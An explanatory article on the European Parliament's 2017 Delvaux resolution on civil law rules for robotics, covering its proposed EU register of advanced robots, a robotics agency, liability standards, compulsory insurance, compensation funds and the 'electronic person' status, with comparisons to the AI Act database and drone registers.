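# The European Parliament's 2017 Delvaux report and its proposal for an EU register of robots

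## What the Delvaux report was and what it could do

The Delvaux report is the usual short name for the text that the European Parliament, the elected chamber of the European Union (EU), adopted on 16 February 2017 as *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. In it, members of the Parliament (MEPs) asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose a directive, an EU law that sets a result and leaves each member state to reach it through national legislation. They wanted it to settle who pays when a robot causes damage. They recommended compulsory insurance, backed by a compensation fund for cases that no insurance covers. They also asked the Commission to study, among other options, a legal status of "electronic person", under which a robot would itself be responsible for making good the damage it causes.

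The same request included a Union-wide register of "advanced robots". MEPs wrote in the annex that the register was for traceability, which they did not define, and to help carry out their other recommendations. Its clearest link to those recommendations is financial, since anyone dealing with a robot could have used its registration number to find out which fund covered it. MEPs may have had wider uses in mind, because they put the register in the second numbered paragraph, among the general principles and well away from the passages on liability, but traceability is the only one they named. The rest of the resolution deals with an ethics charter for engineers and researchers, self-driving vehicles and drones, care and medical robots, and the effect of automation on jobs.

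### Delvaux and the working group

Mady Delvaux (also Mady Delvaux-Stehres) was a Luxembourg MEP in the centre-left Socialists and Democrats group. She was the rapporteur, the MEP who drafts a committee's report and steers it to a vote. She told Weng (2016), in *A European perspective on robot law*, that she was not a scientist. She had studied Latin, Greek and French literature and taught until 1989. She then held ministerial posts covering social security, transport, telecommunications and education before entering the European Parliament in 2014, where she became a vice-chair of the Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI).

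The idea came from RoboLaw, a research project that had just produced guidelines on regulating robotics when Delvaux attended a workshop on it in the autumn of 2014. She told Weng that its results became the cornerstone of Parliament's work. When Parliament later asked the Commission for a law, it was partly asking it to act on research the Commission had funded.

JURI set up a working group on robotics and artificial intelligence on 20 January 2015. The group, which Delvaux chaired, included MEPs from JURI and three other committees: Industry, Research and Energy; Internal Market and Consumer Protection; and Employment and Social Affairs. Every political group had a seat, according to EuropaWire (2015). *Civil law rules on robotics* (Manko, 2017), a briefing from Parliament's research service, counts ten meetings between May 2015 and September 2016, at which the working group heard scientists,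 lawyers and other interested parties. The group kept meeting after Delvaux's draft came out, and the European Parliament's *Working Group on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* lists later meetings on 16 June and 27 September 2016.

The planned scope was broad at first. In an April 2015 interview, which EU Reporter published under the title *Mady Delvaux*, Delvaux said she meant to cover industrial robots, vacuum cleaners, intelligent fridges, surgical robots, drones, cars and artificial intelligence, one type at a time. EU law already dealt with some of these machines. The machinery directive applied to industrial robots, but Delvaux said it covered their speed and some technical parameters, not their intelligence. She also worried that without a European legal framework, robots from outside would "invade" the market, since the United States, China, Korea and Japan had ambitious projects.

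JURI made a more formal case for acting at EU level in the explanatory statement to the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). The committee argued that member states were already developing different national laws, and that these differences would hinder a technology that crosses borders. This was a forecast, and JURI did not point to any national law that had already created an obstacle.

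### Why liability came first

Civil liability is the duty to compensate someone for harm, as distinct from criminal punishment. Only one of the resolution's recitals (numbered considerations before the operative paragraphs) addresses why the work should begin with civil liability, and its only explanation is that MEPs thought this appropriate "in view of the stage reached in the development of robotics and AI". The context suggests other reasons. Civil law is part of JURI's remit, and the committee had set up the working group mainly to draft civil law rules. MEPs also wanted a gradual approach, and they cited Jean Monnet, one of the founders of European integration, as their model. Delvaux also said in an interview on the day of the committee vote, EU Reporter's *Rise of the #robots*, that a framework was needed for robots already on sale or likely to arrive within ten to fifteen years.

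The argument over liability turns on what an injured person has to prove, and there are several possible answers:

- **Fault-based liability.** The injured person has to show that somebody behaved carelessly or wrongly and that this caused the harm.
- **Product liability.** Under Directive 85/374/EEC, the EU's 1985 law on defective products, the producer pays if the injured person proves the damage, a defect in the product and the causal link between the two. Nobody has to prove carelessness.
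- **Strict liability.** As MEPs used the term in the resolution, the injured person has to prove only the damage and its causal link to the robot's harmful functioning.

Suppose a care robot drops a patient, who breaks a hip. Under a fault rule, the patient needs evidence that someone was careless, such as the hospital in how it used the robot. Under the 1985 product liability directive, the patient needs evidence of a defect in the robot. Under strict liability, the patient only needs to show that the robot dropped them and that the fall broke the hip. The last two categories overlap, since lawyers generally treat product liability as one kind of strict liability, as Delvaux did in a recital of the European Parliament's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016). The difference for a robot's victim is that the directive requires a defect. MEPs thought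 existing law fell short here, because a machine that learns from experience may do harm even when no one can identify a defect in its manufacture.

On liability, the central legal question, Delvaux's draft proposed that the future law apply strict liability "as a rule", and a recital suggested starting from the question of who is best placed to insure. The JURI committee removed both passages and instead asked the Commission to evaluate in depth whether to use strict liability or a "risk management approach", which puts liability on the person best able to reduce the risk and deal with its effects, whether or not that person was negligent. Parliament kept the committee's wording.

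Delvaux's own explanation of the choice does not quite match the resolution. In the *Rise of the #robots* interview, she said that strict liability would fall on the manufacturer, who is best placed to limit the damage. Under risk management, she said, somebody would test the robot beforehand to assess the risks, and everyone involved would share the compensation. But MEPs did not say in the resolution that strict liability must fall on the manufacturer, and they mentioned neither testing nor shared compensation when they described risk management. Her version is more concrete and perhaps closer to what she hoped for, but the Commission received the vaguer wording of the resolution.

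### A request under Article 225

Parliament could not introduce the law itself. In most national parliaments a member can introduce a bill. In the EU, according to European Business Review, the Commission has almost all of the right to propose legislation, and Parliament can do so directly only in a few matters, such as its own composition, European elections and the duties of MEPs. On other matters, Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's two founding treaties, allows Parliament to ask the Commission for a proposal if Parliament thinks an EU act is needed (Official Journal of the European Union, *Article 225*, 2016). A legislative initiative report puts such a request to a vote.

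For the robotics report the procedure ran roughly as follows.

1. JURI took up the subject on its own initiative. In the edition of its rules that the European Parliament (2025) has published, a committee needs permission for this from the Conference of Presidents, which brings together Parliament's president and the leaders of its political groups.
2. Delvaux wrote a draft, and other committees sent JURI their opinions on it.
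3. JURI amended the draft, voted on it and sent the result to the full Parliament.
4. The full Parliament debated the text, amended it again and voted.
5. The request went to the Commission, which could either propose a law or give Parliament its reasons for not doing so.

The fourth step requires more support than an ordinary resolution, which passes if more MEPs vote for it than against. Article 225 requires "a majority of its component Members", which means more than half of all MEPs, so abstaining or being absent has the same effect as voting against. The resolution met this requirement with 396 votes in favour.

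The Commission is free to refuse at the fifth step. The article requires it to explain a refusal but sets no deadline and no standard for the reasons. On the day of the vote, Parliament's press service said that the Commission did not have to follow the recommendations but had to state its reasons if it refused. The release appeared as EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017).

The resolution was therefore not a law. It created no register, and it did not require manufacturers to register anything or officials to build a database. If the Commission had proposed the directive, Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, would both have had to agree to it under the legal basis MEPs named, Article 114 of the same treaty, on the EU's internal market. Each member state would then have had to write the directive into national law.

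A European Parliament study of how the Commission answers requests like this one classes them as "non-legislative resolutions", which is a more accurate label than "legislative initiative report". MEPs described the text in different ways in the debate of 15 February (European Parliament, *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok*, verbatim record, 2017). Pavel Svoboda, a Czech member of the centre-right European People's Party, said that the report rightly contained no legislative proposals and only raised questions for later legislation, which accurately described its legal effect. Arne Gericke, a German member of the European Conservatives and Reformists, compared it to a pulp novel that its makers meant to become law. He had a point about its purpose, because MEPs attached recommendations for the content of a directive and asked the Commission to follow them.

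By Parliament's own account, such requests had little effect in practice. Parliament has had the right to make them since the Maastricht Treaty of the early 1990s. In a 2022 resolution, which Parltrack summarises, MEPs complained that until 2019 the Commission had not followed up most of the legislative initiative reports adopted since 2011 with an appropriate proposal. This is not a neutral count, because Parliament was arguing for more power at the time and judged for itself what was "appropriate", but it covers the years in which the robotics resolution reached the Commission. The next Commission, under Ursula von der Leyen, undertook to answer every Article 225 request within three months, as Bion's *Paulo Rangel calls for a direct right of initiative for European Parliament* reports. That promise came too late for the Delvaux report and did not commit the Commission to proposing legislation.

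### The three texts

"The Delvaux report" can refer to any of three documents. The draft of 31 May 2016 is Delvaux's text before other MEPs amended it. The committee report of 27 January 2017 is the version that JURI sent to the full Parliament. The resolution of 16 February 2017 is the text Parliament adopted, and the only one of the three that states the position of Parliament as a whole.

The work took longer than planned. In the spring of 2016 EU Reporter expected a committee vote by the end of May, but only the draft appeared then. In July Delvaux told Weng that JURI would vote at the end of October and the full Parliament in January. But the transport committee adopted its opinion only on 10 November, and the civil liberties committee's opinion is dated 23 November. Neither was among the four committees the draft listed as giving opinions; the committee report lists six. JURI voted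 on 12 January 2017 and the full Parliament five weeks later.

The text grew along the way, from 38 numbered paragraphs to 68, so a paragraph number means little unless it comes with the name of the document. The main passages stand in these places:

| Subject | Draft | Committee report | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of advanced robots | § 2 and annex | § 2 and annex | § 2 and annex |
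| European agency for robotics | § 8 | § 16 | § 16 |
| Standard of liability | § 27 | §§ 53–55 | §§ 53–55 |
| Registration number linked to a fund | § 31(e) | § 59(e) | § 59(e) |
| Electronic person | § 31(f) | § 59(f) | § 59(f) |

The wording on the register, the agency and the electronic person mostly became more cautious between Delvaux's draft and Parliament's resolution. Delvaux had called for an agency, which "should" manage the register, while Parliament asked the Commission to consider an agency, which "could" manage it. Parliament also dropped the reference to the electronic person's "specific rights and obligations" and presented the status as a long-term possibility.

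JURI had already made these retreats before the report reached the full Parliament, where opponents of the electronic person spoke at length. The committee report and the resolution have nearly the same wording on all three subjects. In February, MEPs instead struck out a recital on examining a tax on robots' work, a call for debate on a general basic income, and a suggestion to help consumers claim compensation collectively from manufacturers.

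## Which robots would be registered, and who would keep the register

MEPs asked for a register of "advanced robots" without defining the term, though they had described a "smart robot" one paragraph earlier. In the annex, the passage headed "Registration of smart robots" is about registering advanced robots. Advanced robots may be the same machines as smart robots or a more capable group among them. The Commission was to decide which robots qualified, so the description of a smart robot is the best available guide to what the register might have held.

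### The five marks of a smart robot

In paragraph 1 of the resolution, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose common definitions of "smart autonomous robots" and some related systems. MEPs listed five characteristics of a smart robot for it to take into account:

1. It acquires autonomy through sensors, by exchanging data with its surroundings, or both, and it trades and analyses those data.
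2. It learns from experience and interaction. MEPs marked this criterion as optional.
3. It has "at least a minor physical support", which means some kind of body.
4. It adapts its behaviour and actions to its surroundings.
5. It is not alive in the biological sense.

In a recital, MEPs defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the outside world without external control or influence. They called it purely technological, so a robot needs no will or consciousness to have it. They also treated autonomy as a matter of degree, which is sensible for machines but awkward for a register, because each robot must be either included or left out.

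It is odd that learning is only an optional criterion, since MEPs wanted new liability rules largely because robots that learn can behave unpredictably. A robot that never learns can still meet their description of a smart robot. The Members' Research Service (2017), which writes briefings for MEPs, left learning out when it summarised the committee report.

In the annex, unlike in paragraph 1, MEPs listed learning without marking it as optional and did not mention the absence of life. Delvaux's draft, the European Parliament's *recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), already contained the difference over learning. JURI introduced the other difference when it added the absence of life to paragraph 1 without updating the annex. These look like drafting slips, but Parliament asked for a directive that followed the annex, so the Commission had two slightly different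 lists to work from.

MEPs did not work through any examples. For some familiar machines the list in paragraph 1 gives fairly clear answers:

| Machine | Smart robot? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner that maps a room | Yes | It has sensors and a body, and it changes its route around furniture |
| Fixed factory arm that repeats one path | No | It does not adapt to its surroundings |
| Fixed factory arm that picks loose parts by camera | Yes | It adjusts its movements to what the camera detects |
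| Drone that avoids obstacles by itself | Yes | It senses obstacles and changes course |
| Drone that a pilot steers throughout | Doubtful | It may steady itself in wind, but the pilot takes the decisions |
| Care robot that adjusts its hold on a patient | Yes | It senses the patient's position and responds |
| Chatbot on a website | No | It has no body |

A robot vacuum cleaner easily meets the criteria. This may have been intended, since Delvaux named vacuum cleaners in 2015 among the machines she meant to cover. But few people would call a vacuum cleaner advanced, and the Commission could have left household cleaners out.

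The two factory arms could be the same model with different equipment and software. A factory that fitted a camera to an old arm might turn it into a smart robot years after buying it. A register would need a rule for such changes, but MEPs did not suggest one.

If the server a chatbot runs on counted as its body, the requirement would exclude nothing. A smart speaker is harder to classify, because it has a casing and a microphone and responds to what people in the room say. Delvaux's draft required "a physical support", and JURI changed this to "at least a minor" one, which might be broad enough to include a smart speaker. The requirement clearly leaves out software such as a program that ranks job applicants, even though MEPs wrote about "robotics and AI" throughout the resolution.

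### What traceability could mean

The annex gives traceability as the purpose of the register. That can mean identifying a robot and whoever is responsible for it, or working out why the robot did what it did, which a registration number does not help with. MEPs used the word in the second sense elsewhere in the annex, in a model licence that tells designers to make a robot's decision-making steps "amenable to reconstruction and traceability".

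In paragraph 12 of the resolution, MEPs also called for advanced robots to carry a "black box" that records data on every transaction, including the logic behind the robot's decisions. JURI had added this to Delvaux's draft. After an accident, the register could identify the robot and the black box could help explain its behaviour. MEPs did not connect the two proposals, although both concern "advanced robots".

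They also left most of the practical questions open:

- They did not say whether the manufacturer, importer, owner or user would have to register a robot.
- They set no moment for registration, such as the first sale or first use, and no procedure for resale or scrapping.
- They proposed no penalty for failing to register.
- They did not say what the public could look up, apart from details of the fund linked to a robot's registration number.

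Some missing detail is normal in a request to the Commission, which would have written the actual law, but who registers the robots determines what the register can trace. If owners register their robots, as they do their cars, officials can find the person responsible for a particular machine, but they have to keep up with every sale. They would also hold a list of people with care robots at home, which is close to a list of people who are ill or frail. If manufacturers register robots before selling them, most of the privacy problem disappears, but the register no longer shows where the robots went. MEPs insisted in the resolution on full compliance with EU data protection law but did not apply that to the register.

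Tax was another possible reason to count robots. Delvaux's draft would have made companies disclose how many smart robots they used and how much they saved in social security contributions by using them instead of people. In an opinion published with the committee report, the employment committee suggested looking into a system for companies to give notice before installing robots, also for tax and social security purposes. JURI dropped the disclosure duty and did not take up the notification system.

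### From "should" to "could"

In paragraph 2 of her draft, Delvaux wrote that "a system of registration of advanced robots should be introduced". She limited it only by criteria that the Commission was to establish. She did not say who would run it until the annex, where she gave the job to an EU agency for robotics and artificial intelligence.

JURI rewrote both passages. In paragraph 2 of its report, the committee asked for a "comprehensive Union system" of registration, but only "where relevant and necessary for specific categories of robots". It also asked the Commission to investigate whether it would be desirable for an agency to manage the system. In the annex, it changed the wording from saying that an agency "should" manage the register to saying that one "could", if the EU created it.

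The limit to specific categories came at least partly from Kaja Kallas, an Estonian liberal MEP. Parltrack's *Activities of Kaja KALLAS related to 2015/2103(INL)* lists an amendment under which a register "could be introduced where relevant and necessary for specific subcategories of robots". JURI accepted the condition but kept Delvaux's "should" instead of "could". The resulting wording is somewhat inconsistent, since a register of selected categories is not very comprehensive. Kallas proposed the same condition for compulsory insurance, and JURI accepted that too.

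JURI did not add the condition to the annex, where the registration system still covers advanced robots in general. The full Parliament voted separately on parts of paragraph 2 but did not change its wording.

### The proposed agency

Kallas also tried to delete the proposal for the agency. JURI kept the proposal, which became paragraph 16, but replaced Delvaux's call for the agency's "creation" with a request to consider its "designation". That could also mean giving the role to an existing body.

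The agency would supply technical, ethical and regulatory expertise to public authorities in the EU and its member states. In paragraph 17, MEPs wanted it to monitor uses of robotics across sectors, identify best-practice standards and recommend regulation where appropriate. It would also define new principles and address possible consumer protection problems. Parliament expected an annual report on robotics from the Commission, and from the agency if it were created.

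Only paragraph 2 and the annex mention keeping a register, which is not among these tasks and fits poorly with them. MEPs described an advisory body with no power to license or inspect robots or to fine anyone. Running a register is administrative work, and someone has to pursue people who do not register.

MEPs wanted the agency to employ regulators and outside technical and ethical experts. Delvaux told Weng that it should have engineers and specialists in robotics, as well as lawyers and philosophers. She thought it could speak for Europe internationally, especially on common standards. Neither she nor Parliament said how many people it would need.

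Delvaux's draft was inconsistent about cost. She wanted the agency to have "a proper budget" but stated that the proposal would have no financial implications. JURI corrected this, and in paragraph 67 of the resolution MEPs acknowledged that setting up a new EU agency would have financial implications. They gave no figure, and they overlooked the register, which would cost money whoever ran it.

The roboticist Alan Winfield welcomed the agency in Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017). He argued that people trust airliners partly because aviation has tough safety certification and thorough accident investigation, and that robots urgently need certification standards too. This is a good argument for a safety regulator, but a weaker one for the agency in the resolution, because MEPs did not give the agency the power to certify robots or investigate accidents. They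 did want investigators to have access to a robot's source code, input data and construction details, but did not say who the investigators would be.

### The case for registration and the objections

MEPs said little about the register's purpose, so its defenders have to rely on what it could do in practice. Its clearest use is after an accident. A patient injured by a care robot may not know who made, owns or insures it, and a registration number on the casing could help the patient find out some of this.

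A register could also help with recalls, because authorities who found a fault in one robot could use it to look for others of the same model. The internal market committee had asked for national powers to order recalls, though not for a register to support them. JURI adopted its call for "effective market surveillance" but left out the recall powers. Manufacturers often have serial numbers and customer records already, and they can reach connected robots through software updates. A public register would therefore be most useful where the manufacturer had closed down or the robot had changed hands.

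A single EU register might also spare companies a separate one in each member state. MEPs wanted companies to need testing, certification and market approval in only one member state, and a shared register would fit that approach. But they did not name any country that was planning its own register.

Industry's complaint about bureaucracy goes back to a Reuters report of 21 June 2016, which Fortune published as *Robots Could Soon Be Classified as ‘Electronic Persons’ in Europe* (2016). Patrick Schwarzkopf headed the robotics and automation department of VDMA, a German engineering association whose members included Siemens and the robot maker Kuka. He told reporters at a Munich trade fair that a legal framework with electronic persons might come in 50 years, but not in 10. The next quotation in the report is "We think it would be very bureaucratic and would stunt the development of robotics."

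In that order, "it" seems to mean the legal framework with electronic persons. Schwarzkopf did not mention the register in the remarks that Reuters quoted. Associations Now (2016), a publication about trade and professional associations, described the agency, the register and compulsory insurance, then used the words about bureaucracy as a heading for VDMA's response. This made the remark appear to apply to all three. That broader reading has some support, because Reuters also reported that VDMA found the proposals as a whole too complicated and too early, but the remark is still weak evidence of what industry thought about registration in particular.

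The amount of bureaucracy would depend on who had to register what. Manufacturers would have little to do if they entered each new model once, but having millions of households register their robot vacuum cleaners would be a nuisance with almost no benefit. After VDMA's criticism, JURI limited registration to categories where it was "relevant and necessary", which partly addresses the concern about bureaucracy.

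The scope remains vague because JURI named no categories of robot. A maker of factory arms could not tell from the three texts whether it would have to register anything. Parliament could argue that a fixed list of robots would soon be out of date. That is reasonable, but without a list nobody could estimate the register's cost or usefulness from the resolution.

Some MEPs also worried about acting too soon. In the published committee amendments, Angel Dzhambazki, a Bulgarian conservative, wanted a recital to warn against "over-regulation at a too early stage" and against mandatory obligations for member states. JURI preferred Kallas's milder wording, that future initiatives should not stifle innovation, which left room for a compulsory register.

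### What exists now

The EU has no general register of advanced robots, but two later systems overlap with the idea, one for AI systems and one for drones.

The EU's 2024 AI Act provides for a database of high-risk AI systems, which the Commission sets up and maintains under Article 71. Article 49 requires providers, broadly the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, to register themselves and their systems before putting them on the market. Public authorities that use such systems must also register their use. The duty applies to systems with uses listed in Annex III of the act, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. Much of the database will be public, but entries on law enforcement, migration and border control go into a restricted section. Providers of high-risk systems for critical infrastructure register them nationally.

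The AI Act database is nearly the reverse of the 2017 idea. It lists types of AI system, not individual machines, whether or not the system is part of a robot. It covers software that ranks job applicants but leaves out most robots. If the AI in a robot is high-risk only because it is a safety component of a machine or medical device, Article 49 does not apply. A care robot's AI system would belong in the database if, for example, its maker intended it to recognise patients' emotions, which is an Annex III use. The list of uses also defines the scope more clearly than the term "advanced robot" did.

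The high-risk rules for Annex III systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them in a package called the Digital Omnibus. It also proposed that providers should no longer have to register systems used in a listed area if they judge them not to be high-risk. In May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 and to keep that registration duty. Registration depends on the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so in practice it does not start until those rules apply.

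Drone registration is closer to the 2017 idea, because it concerns physical machines and the people responsible for them. Under EU rules that have applied since 31 December 2020, each member state keeps its own register. It usually lists operators rather than individual drones, and each operator puts one registration number on all their drones. Operators must register if their drone weighs at least 250 grams, or if it is lighter but has a camera or another sensor that can capture personal data and is not a toy. Only drones whose design needs certification, which are meant for the riskiest flights, are registered individually.

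In paragraph 30 of the resolution, MEPs asked the Commission to examine a compulsory tracking and identification system for drones, which the civil liberties committee had suggested. Many drones must now broadcast their operator's registration number, their own serial number and their position during flight.

| | 2017 register | AI Act database | Drone registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Advanced robots, probably one by one | Types of high-risk AI system, and their use by public authorities | Mostly operators; individual drones if certified |
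| Who registers | Not stated | Providers and public authorities | Operators, or owners of certified drones |
| Who keeps it | Possibly an EU agency | The Commission | National authorities |
| Main purpose | Traceability and support for the other recommendations | Public transparency and help for regulators | Finding the person responsible for a flight |

No EU body closely resembles the agency that MEPs had in mind. The nearest is the AI Office, which the Commission set up within its own administration in 2024. It has technical experts and helps to apply the AI Act consistently across member states, but it has no special responsibility for robots. It also does more than advise, since it supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, which are large models that can perform many tasks. For drones, the EU Aviation Safety Agency prepares technical rules and leaves the registers to national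 authorities.

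## Insurance, compensation funds and the electronic person

The register's financial purpose rests on MEPs' view that existing liability law falls short. The European Parliament gave its reasons in recitals AB to AI of the resolution, where "AI" is only a recital number. Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. A robot that learns from its own experience behaves somewhat unpredictably.
2. When it causes damage, there may be no human who could have foreseen and avoided it.
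3. Existing law mostly requires the victim to find such a human or to prove that the robot was defective.
4. Some victims may therefore get no compensation.

### How large is the gap?

Robots vary in how unpredictable they are, and MEPs wrote only of "a certain degree" of unpredictability. A manufacturer can turn off a robot's learning before selling it, so that customers get the same robot that was tested. Even a robot that keeps learning is mostly unpredictable in the details. The maker of a delivery robot cannot know when it will hit a cyclist, but can easily foresee that it might. Many national laws already deal with a similar risk from animals by making the keeper pay for the harm an animal does, even if the keeper was not careless.

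MEPs also overstated how hard it is to find someone responsible. In recital AF they wrote that where a robot takes autonomous decisions, traditional rules "would not make it possible to identify the party responsible". But in the two recitals before it they accepted that existing liability rules apply to robots, and that a manufacturer, operator, owner or user could be strictly liable.

JURI had commissioned a study of the draft from Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the Université d'Artois. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, Nevejans (2016) considered who should be liable when a robot causes harm. In her view, someone who writes an application for a robot with open-source software should pay for harm the application causes. The designer or producer should pay for a faulty algorithm, and the user or owner for harm the robot does in use or while still learning. Liability is harder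 to assign when one shop after another hires a self-learning robot for product demonstrations, because after an accident nobody may be able to tell which shop taught it the harmful behaviour. Lawmakers can close this kind of gap by naming a liable party in advance, and Nevejans proposed the firm that hires the robot out, unless the evidence points elsewhere.

MEPs made a stronger case about the 1985 product liability directive, though they described it too narrowly. They wrote that it covers only "manufacturing defects", but under the directive a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, so a bad design or a missing warning can also count. Nevejans thought that some harm from robots' new abilities could count as a defect. But the victim has to prove the defect, which is difficult and expensive with learning software. The producer can also avoid liability by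 showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. This defence might help the maker of a robot that learned unsafe behaviour in its owner's home.

Some victims will struggle to prove their case, and some defendants will be unable to pay. These problems are a good reason to ease the rules of proof and make insurance compulsory. They do little to justify making the robot itself liable, because a robot with no money cannot compensate anyone.

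### What MEPs requested and what they wanted studied

Paragraphs 52 to 59 of the resolution mix firm requests with ideas for the Commission to look into, and the annex is sometimes firmer than the paragraphs.

| Idea | Paragraphs 52 to 59 | Annex |
|---|---|---|
| No special limits on compensation for injury | Requested (§ 52) | Requested |
| Strict liability or risk management | Commission to evaluate (§ 53) | Commission to evaluate |
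| Compulsory insurance | A possible solution (§ 57) and an option to study (§ 59(a)) | "Should be established" |
| Fund for uninsured damage | A possible supplement (§ 58) | "Should" supplement the insurance |
| Limited liability for those who pay into a fund | Option to study (§ 59(c)) | Not mentioned |
| Registration number linked to a fund | Option to study (§ 59(e)) | Register requested, but no link to a fund |
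| Electronic person | Option to study (§ 59(f)) | Not mentioned |

MEPs were therefore requesting compulsory insurance, despite the tentative wording of paragraphs 57 and 59. The main text and the annex differ on its scope, because Kallas's "relevant and necessary" condition appears in point 59(a) but not in the annex. MEPs also did not settle who would buy the policy. The annex suggests the producer, while point 59(a) refers to "producers, or owners". In paragraph 57, MEPs said that car insurance covers human mistakes, whereas robot insurance should cover everyone in the chain who might be responsible.

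In paragraph 52, MEPs said the law should not restrict the type or amount of compensation for injured people merely because "a non-human agent" caused the harm. They excluded damage to property from this protection, so the law could still cap compensation for it.

In paragraph 56 of the resolution, MEPs reversed one of Delvaux's ideas. She had written in her draft, published in 2016, that the more autonomous a robot is, "the lower other parties' responsibility should be". The people behind a highly autonomous robot would then have owed little, and the robot itself might have had to cover the rest. MEPs instead made the trainer's responsibility increase with the robot's autonomy and the length of its training. They added that, at least for the present, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot".

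They did not say who counts as a trainer, which could be the manufacturer's engineers or the hospital staff who teach a robot a ward's routine. Nevejans had warned that judges unfamiliar with the technology might find Delvaux's version hard to apply, and the new version is no easier to apply. She also pointed out that special rules for smart robots would make courts decide in each case whether a robot was smart, probably with an expert's help. She suggested applying the same rules to all robots. A register could also have helped if it recorded how officials had classified each machine.

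### The fund and the registration number

Under point 59(e), the register would also link each robot to its compensation fund. Anyone dealing with a robot could use its individual registration number to look up the nature of the fund, the limits of its liability for property damage, and the names and functions of the contributors. A shopkeeper could check these details before letting a delivery robot in, while a pedestrian would more likely need them after an accident, to find out where to claim.

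In point 59(d), MEPs asked the Commission to choose between one general fund for all smart autonomous robots and a separate fund for each category. A robot's registration number would add little under a general fund, because every robot's entry would name the same one. It would be more useful with separate funds, but a fund for a small category could run out after one bad accident. MEPs also left open whether contributors would pay once, when the robot went on the market, or regularly throughout its life. Regular payments would require someone to keep track of who owned the robot.

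In an invented example, a delivery robot turns off the pavement and causes a crash. The damage to a parked car and a house comes to €80,000 and a cyclist's injuries to €120,000. The robot's fund holds €50,000, and there is no insurance.

In point 31(c) of the draft, Delvaux had suggested that people could claim for property damage only up to the limits of the fund, while other claims would have no such limit. If the whole fund goes to the property owners, they receive €50,000 and lose €30,000. The cyclist can still claim the full €120,000 from whoever is liable. But Delvaux did not say that property owners would be first in line, and the result changes if they are not:

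| How the fund is shared | Property loss never paid | Injury claim left for others to pay |
|---|---|---|
| All to the property owners | €30,000 | €120,000 |
| In proportion to the losses | €60,000 | €90,000 |
| Cyclist first | €80,000 | €70,000 |

The resolution is even less specific. In point 59(c), MEPs kept the idea of limited liability for people who pay into a fund or jointly take out insurance, but they removed the sentence explaining how the cap would work. The reference to limits for property damage in point 59(e) is left over from that scheme. MEPs did not say how large a fund should be, who would refill it after a claim, or who would owe the cyclist the rest.

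### What an electronic person would be

In point 59(f), MEPs envisaged the status of electronic person for "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots". This status is usually compared to that of a company, which the law treats as a person that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. If a company cannot pay its debts, its shareholders normally lose only what they invested. *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'* (Delcker, 2018) recounts that Pope Innocent IV had already granted personhood to monasteries in the thirteenth century. Nextgov (2017) reported in January that Delvaux was recommending a degree of personhood like that of companies, though she insisted that robots "will never be humans".

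A company has directors who act for it, and it gets its money from investors and customers. MEPs provided neither for the electronic person. Delvaux's draft had come closer to a real legal person. It included "specific rights and obligations" and a source of income, since the fund could have received investments, donations and payments made to robots for their services. MEPs removed both. They also put the status off to "the long run", wrote that it would only "possibly" apply to robots that make autonomous decisions or deal independently with others, and cut a recital in which Delvaux had called it "more and more urgent" to decide whether robots should have a legal status.

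These changes made the idea less alarming but less workable. Stephan Appt, a technology lawyer, pointed out in Pinsent Masons' *EU laws should recognise liability of robots, says MEP* that suing a machine requires "an underlying pot of money", which he expected manufacturers to provide. An electronic person with no income of its own would be little more than a name for a fund that humans had paid into.

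Still, its defenders have a better case than the talk of robot rights suggests. The victim would have a single defendant and need not work out whether the manufacturer, programmer, owner or trainer was to blame. Those parties could divide the liability among themselves afterwards. Insurers could cover each robot individually, and the register would list each robot's cover. None of this requires a robot to be conscious. "This doesn't mean the robot is self-conscious, or can marry another robot," the corporate lawyer Stefania Lucchetti told Delcker.

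But insurance can do most of this without a new kind of legal person. EU law lets people injured in a road accident claim directly from the car's insurer, even though the car is not a legal person. Personality might add more in contract law, where MEPs also worried about machines that choose business partners, negotiate terms and conclude agreements. Most of those machines, though, would be programs without a body, which the report's description of a smart robot excludes. Courts can also treat whoever uses such a program as the party to the contract.

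### The objections

Nevejans had called legal personality for robots "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate" in her study. She argued that if a human acts on the robot's behalf, the electronic person is an elaborate fiction with no purpose, and if nobody does, the law is treating a machine without consciousness or will as a participant in legal life. She preferred insurance, perhaps with a compensation fund. The first half of her argument goes too far, since humans also act on behalf of companies, and there the fiction is useful because it keeps the company's money and debts separate from those of its owners.

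She also asked whether a care robot with rights could demand a salary before looking after an elderly person. Delvaux's draft gave grounds for the question because it mentioned both rights and payments, but the objection applies much less to the resolution.

In the spring of 2018 Nevejans led an open letter to the Commission against the electronic person. It had 156 signatories from 14 countries when Delcker saw it in April, and 257 by 8 June, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018). The signatories wanted European rules for robotics, but they called the new status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (Cuddy, 2018, *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*). They thought MEPs had overestimated what robots could do, partly because of science fiction.

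The letter, which UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* reproduces, goes through three legal models:

- **A natural person.** The robot would acquire human rights, such as dignity and citizenship, in conflict with European human rights law.
- **A company.** This model assumes that humans represent and direct the legal person, which the signatories said was not true of a robot.
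- **A trust**, in which one person manages property for another's benefit. This would be very complicated, and it would still need a human trustee.

The human rights argument is weak, because lawmakers can grant some rights and duties without the rest. Companies, for example, can own property but cannot vote or marry. MEPs also had not proposed the human model. The objection to the company model is stronger, because someone would have to receive the lawsuit and pay the compensation. A law could require a human representative for each robot, but the new status was supposed to make one unnecessary.

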